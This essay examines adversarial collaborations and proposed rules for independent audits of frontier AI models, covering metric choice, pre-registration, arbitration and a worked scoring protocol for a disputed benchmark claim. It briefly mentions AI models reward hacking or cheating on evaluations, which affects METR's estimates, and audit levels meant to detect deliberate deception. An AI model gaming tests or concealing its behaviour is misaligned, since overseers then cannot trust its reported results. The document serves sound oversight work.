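In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together, usually with a neutral arbiter. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman described the method in a 2001 paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a well-known error in judging probability. People read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and many judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that people stop making the error when they estimate how many women out of 100 fit each description. He also thought some readers took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, so he proposed two clearer phrases, "and are" and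 "who are". He predicted that either phrase would stop the error, but Kahneman agreed only about "who are".

They ran three experiments with Mellers as arbiter. Asking for numbers did not by itself eliminate the error, whichever phrase they used. But the error disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases when they removed unrelated items from the list of descriptions. Each man had been partly right, and they published different interpretations of the results.

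Their paper proposes rules for later collaborations. Before the experiment, each side should say which results would change its mind, and the arbiter should record the answers. Both should expect the first study to be inconclusive and allow each other to propose another. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other withdraws.

These projects have been most successful when the rivals had unknowingly used different procedures. In the 1980s, Gary Latham found that workers performed about as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez found that helping to set goals improved performance. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they discovered that Latham had explained the reasons for his assigned goals and Erez had given hers curtly. Their joint experiments, published in 1988, showed that this difference accounted for most of the disagreement.

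A later collaboration traced conflicting results to a metric. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as facilitator, and both revised their conclusions. They reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people. The 2010 questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, because most people gave the most positive answers.

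Disputes between theories with committed supporters have been harder to settle. In a project published in 2025, supporters of two theories of consciousness registered conflicting predictions, and neutral teams tested those predictions on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

Large changes of mind seem to be rare, though too few projects have been published to calculate a reliable rate. Nelson Cowan and colleagues, who spent years on a joint programme about memory, concluded in 2020 that senior researchers will not usually abandon their theories, although shared evidence forces them to adopt more similar versions. A 2024 project by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the danger to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable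 catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion between the groups, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

### Procedures that need an unchanging object

An umpire's assay can settle a dispute because the reserved sample is the same material that both sides tested, and it stays the same even if the refiner has melted down the rest of the lot. A developer can change a hosted AI model, its harness or its safeguards without changing the model's name, so an umpire who tests it a month later may be testing something else. A frozen copy would solve this only if it included the harness and the rules for routing prompts, and the verdict would apply only to that copy.

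Drug trials can take years because the drug stays the same. Companies test some drugs together with a diagnostic device that helps select patients. Under the FDA's guidance, the agency may have grounds to rescind its agreement if the manufacturer alters that device during the trial in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. For software that changes every month, such alterations would be routine, and the FDA's 45-day review would take longer than most versions lasted.

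A car design usually stays on sale for several years, so a crash rating remains useful to later buyers. A rating for software that is updated monthly could be out of date by the time it appeared. Printing the date on the rating would warn buyers, but they still wouldn't know whether the new version was better or worse. Adversarial collaborations take even longer, so one about a particular model would probably finish after its developer had replaced the model. A finding that held across many models could remain useful.

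Of these fields, financial auditing is the best suited to things that keep changing, because a company's accounts describe a period that has ended. An auditor could likewise check in June whether an AI agent's emails in March had followed a policy, even if the developer had since replaced the agent, provided that someone had kept complete records. Some other practices also don't require a stable system: exchanging results simultaneously, naming an umpire beforehand, charging the loser for the test and disclosing why an auditor left.

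## Proposed rules for AI audits

Outside evaluators of the leading AI models mostly work under private contracts that developers negotiate case by case. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Researchers, companies and government institutes have proposed common rules for this work. Their proposals detail what auditors should see and publish, but most are vague about who decides when a developer rejects the result.

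### How an audit would run

The fullest account is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. They propose that the auditor define the metrics, decide how to elicit the behaviour being tested and set the criteria for success, instead of checking tests the company picked. A contract would fix the audit's scope and the auditor's responsibilities. They also recommend pre-registration, which would stop either side from choosing a metric after seeing which one gives the result it prefers. The company would need the auditor's consent to view, keep or train on the test items.

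Once the auditor has a draft, the company can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the preliminary conclusions. The auditor documents these responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record, so readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor dealt with it.

How much an audit can settle depends on its depth, and the proposal defines four levels. In a first-level audit, a small team spends a few weeks with the model and takes most of what the company says on trust, at a loosely estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. In a second-level audit, which costs perhaps $1 million or more, auditors gather direct evidence over several months and can catch a company that has published only its favourable results. The third and fourth levels, meant to detect concealment and deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. Settling the dispute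 over OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath would have required a second-level audit, because an auditor would have had to reproduce the company's internal test to find out what produced the higher score.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the missing evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"). *Frontier AI Auditing* cites ISA 705, the accounting standard described earlier, as a precedent. But under that standard, missing evidence alone never justifies an adverse opinion. An auditor who followed it closely would report that nobody could check the claim, rather than call it false.

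If a failed test blocks a release but an unchecked claim does not, a developer that expects to fail does better by withholding its logs. If a release requires a supported claim, withholding them gains the developer nothing, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what they contain. This requirement can therefore have the same effect as an adverse inference without asking the auditor to assert something unproved.

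For disagreements that remain unresolved after these steps, the proposal calls for mediation or arbitration. It does not specify who appoints the arbitrator, who pays, whether the ruling binds both sides, or how long it may take, beyond a provision that disputes should not significantly delay the audit. For disputes over refused access, it refers readers to organisations that it discusses elsewhere. The clearest candidate among them is a proposed "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. This body would set standards, accredit auditors, and fine or disqualify bad ones, but its listed duties don't include settling disputes between auditors and companies. It would also find it hard to judge impartially, since it would have written the standards and accredited one of the parties.

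### What the other standards cover

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, issued a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need to be able to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

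SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published the practices it follows under the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, and it publishes corrections to its mistakes. Its practices don't include a way for a developer who disputes a finding to appeal to an outsider.

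A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three jobs its members may give an outside assessor: confirming the developer's own tests, applying different methods of the assessor's choosing, or supplying expertise the developer lacks. Only the second lets the assessor choose the metric freely, and the developer decides which job to commission. Assessors receive the minimum information necessary. The report recommends re-running tests whose results are surprising or close to a decision threshold, where disputes are most likely, but it does not explain what should happen if the re-run gives a different result.

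Other documents mainly concern disclosure. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the claim they tested, the test's content, the exact system, the budget, how they drew out the system's performance, and how they checked for problems such as reward hacking. It also asks them to explain why they disqualified any successes and to show how much the result depends on that judgement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar standard for developers' published reports on their own models, starting with chemical and biological risks.

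Governments have begun to agree on methods too. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which regards outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The UK AISI, a member, expects the network's first guidance on best practice to make evaluations easier to compare. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what they want to find out, so readers can judge whether the metric suits the purpose.

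Disclosure would have shortened several of the disputes described earlier. If OpenAI had stated the computing budget behind each of its two o3 scores, outsiders would not have spent months guessing what the higher one meant, though they could still have disagreed about which score to put in the headline.

### A scheme with a binding ruling

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards specifying who would settle disputes. It discusses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

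The verifier first records a plan with the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence it needs. It then documents and justifies any change to the plan. A separate oversight body checks that the verifier's requests for information are proportionate. A company that objects to a request must offer an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final, legally binding decision.

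The verifier's report distinguishes what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess. It also separates the planned tests from later exploration. This resolves a tension in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where auditors pre-register their tests but may also change the scope as they learn more. An auditor can report an unexpected finding without presenting it as a result of the tests both sides agreed to.

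If the company fixes a fault, the verifier retests the system and looks for new problems caused by the fix. If the company disputes a finding, a panel of verifiers who were not involved in the original work gives an independent opinion. Unresolved issues stay visible in the record. A company could thus be forced to hand over its logs but not necessarily to accept the panel's conclusions about them.

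| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | SecureBio, under AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the metric | Auditor | Auditor | Developer or assessor, depending on the job | Verifier, using approved methods |
| Fixed beforehand | Scope, and preferably metric and criteria | Not specified | Not specified | Written plan, with changes logged |
| Access | In proportion to risk and depth of audit | Near-final model, and a version without safeguards on request | Minimum necessary | What the plan justifies |
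| Objections | Documented, with the auditor's response | Developer can identify confidential material | Not specified | Documented, and visible if unresolved |
| Who rules | An unnamed arbitrator | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | Binding authority on access, expert panel on findings |
| What follows | Pressure from buyers, insurers or regulators | Published report | Advice to the developer | Correction and retest, then a regulator or court if needed |

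### Who should choose the metric

An auditor who chooses the metric can test for problems the developer would rather not examine. The developer can then call the choice arbitrary, and sometimes it will be right. Frontier Model Forum members note that, without technical standards, assessors design their tests so differently that their results are hard to compare. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and laboratory staff belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about AI risk. An auditor from those circles may overlook risks that the others don't worry about.

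If the developer chooses what an audit measures, the audit can be flawless and still miss what matters. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the US government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Audits limited to these risks would exclude a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline or a hiring tool that screens out disabled applicants, though the limit may be sensible for an emergency power, which governments should seldom use.

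One proposal is to report both sides' numbers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's. Readers who see both figures can use the one that fits their purpose, as they could when ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores from two harnesses.

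Reporting results under both metrics is less helpful when a regulator has to make a single decision. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of that limit, depending on whether cheating counts as failure or success. The regulator could require safeguards when either estimate exceeds 24 hours or only when both do, but choosing between those rules amounts to choosing a metric.

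A better arrangement would let whoever is responsible for the decision choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. For a purchase, that would be the customer; for a public danger, a legislature. The auditor would choose how to measure it, and the developer could publish any additional figures. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar division, in which lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need verification, a standards body would approve the methods, and verifiers would not decide which risks deserve regulation.

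The membership of the standards body would then matter a great deal. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Such a body needs developers' knowledge, but as voting members they would have more influence over the metric than carmakers have at Euro NCAP.

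Choosing the metric also gives auditors less independence if someone else controls the test. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the computing, funding and model access were at most partly independent. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and nothing in the published record indicates that Kenya ran any of the models.

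### Contesting a finding or contesting the rule

*CrossAudit* (2026) distinguishes between contesting a finding and contesting the rule behind it. A developer contests a finding by arguing that the auditor tested the wrong version, lost some answers to a server fault or misapplied the scoring rule. If that challenge succeeds, the verdict should change. A developer contests the rule by arguing that the threshold is too high or that the metric is the wrong one, and success should change only future audits.

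The main reason not to change a threshold after an audit is that the losing side already knows the result. If a developer that scored 22% could have the threshold lowered to 20%, the threshold would never have constrained it, and an auditor could just as easily ask for 30% after a score of 28%. Pre-registration would then achieve very little, as it does in drug trials when researchers switch outcomes. Other developers may have passed or failed under the same rule, and they could fairly complain if it changed for one company.

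Some objections could be challenges to either the rule or a finding. The hidden tests for one SWE-bench Verified problem required a function name that was not in the instructions. If the contract counts a problem as solved when the fix passes the tests, a developer whose working fix failed is contesting the rule. If it counts a problem as solved when the fix works, and treats the tests as evidence, the developer is contesting a finding and should win. Contracts should therefore state both the purpose of a test and how it works, and specify which takes precedence.

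Waiting for the next audit could also be dangerous if the agreed test missed a serious hazard. A regulator with separate emergency powers could restrict the model without changing the earlier verdict. The record would show that the developer passed the test and that the test was inadequate.

### Objections to arbitrating AI audits

If the parties fix a metric beforehand, the developer can aim for it, and systems can score better without improving at the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping the goals stable and changing the tests. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. It also reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. Reporting only summaries makes disputes harder to settle, because the developer can't identify scoring mistakes. The contract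 could allow only the arbitrator to see the results for each task.

Delay may be a bigger problem in disputes over AI than in those over metal or accounts, because developers change their systems so often. If a finding had no effect until the arbitrator ruled, a developer about to replace its model would gain by objecting to everything. But if it took effect immediately, a careless auditor could hold up a sound release. The contract should specify when a finding takes effect, based on the possible harm. For instance, a finding that a safeguard has failed could take effect immediately, while a disputed advertising claim could stay up with a notice beside it.

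Developers also have confidential information to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Two days before that announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

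An arbitrator could read the secret material without publishing it, if it still exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions placing evaluators' notes in escrow with a third party, and warns that too much developer control over the notes could undermine an assessment's independence. Escrowed notes would serve the same purpose as the sealed metal sample that a refiner sets aside for the umpire.

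Sometimes the party under audit doesn't have the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data, which impeded their audits. An arbitrator with authority over only the agency could not have fixed this, so Kalkar and colleagues argue that the law should also require developers to share information about systems that others use.

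Auditors that rely on developers for work face the same pressure to be lenient as financial auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of companies and verifiers would choose and pay the verifier, and a protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and panel reviews. The same reserve could pay a referee, so a small auditor could afford to defend a correct finding.

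Even with a fund, auditors would still depend on access that developers mostly grant voluntarily. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, and argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. A developer that can set the terms of access alone can also tighten them after an unfavorable report.

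There is also no body that everyone accepts as neutral. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Accounting firms have commercial clients, and government institutes have national interests. New state laws partly address this problem. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have yearly audits by competent, financially independent outsiders. California will designate qualified verifiers but won't require anyone to use them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the bodies that might settle disputes as "nascent".

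The two sides can name a referee in their contract, as metal traders do, without waiting for such a body. But a contract binds only those who sign it. ProPublica had no contract with Northpointe, the ACLU had none with Amazon, and neither company had agreed to accept anyone's ruling. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public might never learn which side was right. For public claims, the developer could promise in advance to accept a named referee's published decision on any challenge that meets stated conditions.

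### A protocol with numbers

Suppose a developer tells a customer that its model can solve at least 25% of a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A third party has written the problems, and the developer has never seen them. Before any test, the developer and the customer's auditor agree to the following terms:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's average success rate on these 300 problems, with one attempt at each, is at least 25% |
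| Version | A frozen copy, including its safeguards and the rules for routing prompts, which the referee keeps |
| Harness | The developer's public agent, without web access |
| Budget | One million tokens per problem |
| Scoring | A correct final answer counts; refusals, timeouts and answers copied from the scorer's files fail; the referee repeats any attempt lost to a server fault |
| Margin of error | 5 percentage points |
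| Referee | A named laboratory that works for neither side and re-runs the test if either asks |

The standard error of a 25% score on 300 problems is 2.5 points, and the parties chose a margin of twice that. The referee will rule that the test supports the claim if the model solves at least 90 problems (30%) and contradicts it if the model solves 60 or fewer (20%). A result in between leaves the claim undecided. The chance of a wrong ruling from one run is at most about 3%.

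The auditor runs the test first and reports 18%. The developer objects, so the referee runs it again, and the referee's result replaces the auditor's. Three results show how the contract works:

| Referee's result | Ruling | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 96 solved (32%) | Supported | The auditor corrects its report and pays for the re-run |
| 69 solved (23%) | Undecided | The referee tries every problem three more times |
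| 51 solved (17%) | Contradicted | The developer withdraws the claim, refunds the customer and pays for the re-run |

In the second case, pooling all four runs gives 1,200 attempts and halves the margin to 2.5 points. The claim now stands if the model solves 27.5% or more of them and fails if it solves 22.5% or less. If the model solved 258 of the 1,200, or 21.5%, the referee would rule against the developer. If the score still fell between the limits, the developer could publish it but not the claim, and the two sides would split the cost. Allowing a second look raises the chance of a wrong ruling to about 5%, so cautious parties might widen the margin slightly.

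These terms favour neither side in a close case, but they make it hard to prove a claim that is only just true. A developer whose model really solves 30% of the problems would win outright on the first run only about half the time, compared with 97% of the time if the model solved 35%. A developer that wanted more certainty could claim a lower score or pay for four runs from the start. Four runs would raise the 30% model's chance to about 97%. Repeated runs help because the claim concerns these 300 problems, whereas a claim about mathematics problems in general would need more problems.

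The contract can also cover objections to a finding. Suppose the referee counts 58 correct answers, a count that contradicts the claim. The developer shows that 12 of the official answers are wrong and that its model had solved 9 of those problems. Independent mathematicians confirm this. The total rises to 67, or 22.3%, and the ruling changes to undecided.

Suppose the referee counts 96 correct answers, but the auditor finds from the model's work that it reached 27 of them by guessing a formula and checking it numerically, without deriving the result. The developer agrees about all 27. Without them the total is 69, or 23%, which would leave the claim undecided. Under the contract, success means correct final answers, so the referee must rule for the developer. The auditor objects that the customer wanted a model that can do mathematics, and the developer replies that the customer wanted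 correct answers. Running the test again would not settle this, and the referee has no authority to choose between the two standards. The customer could decide which kind of answer to pay for in the next contract.
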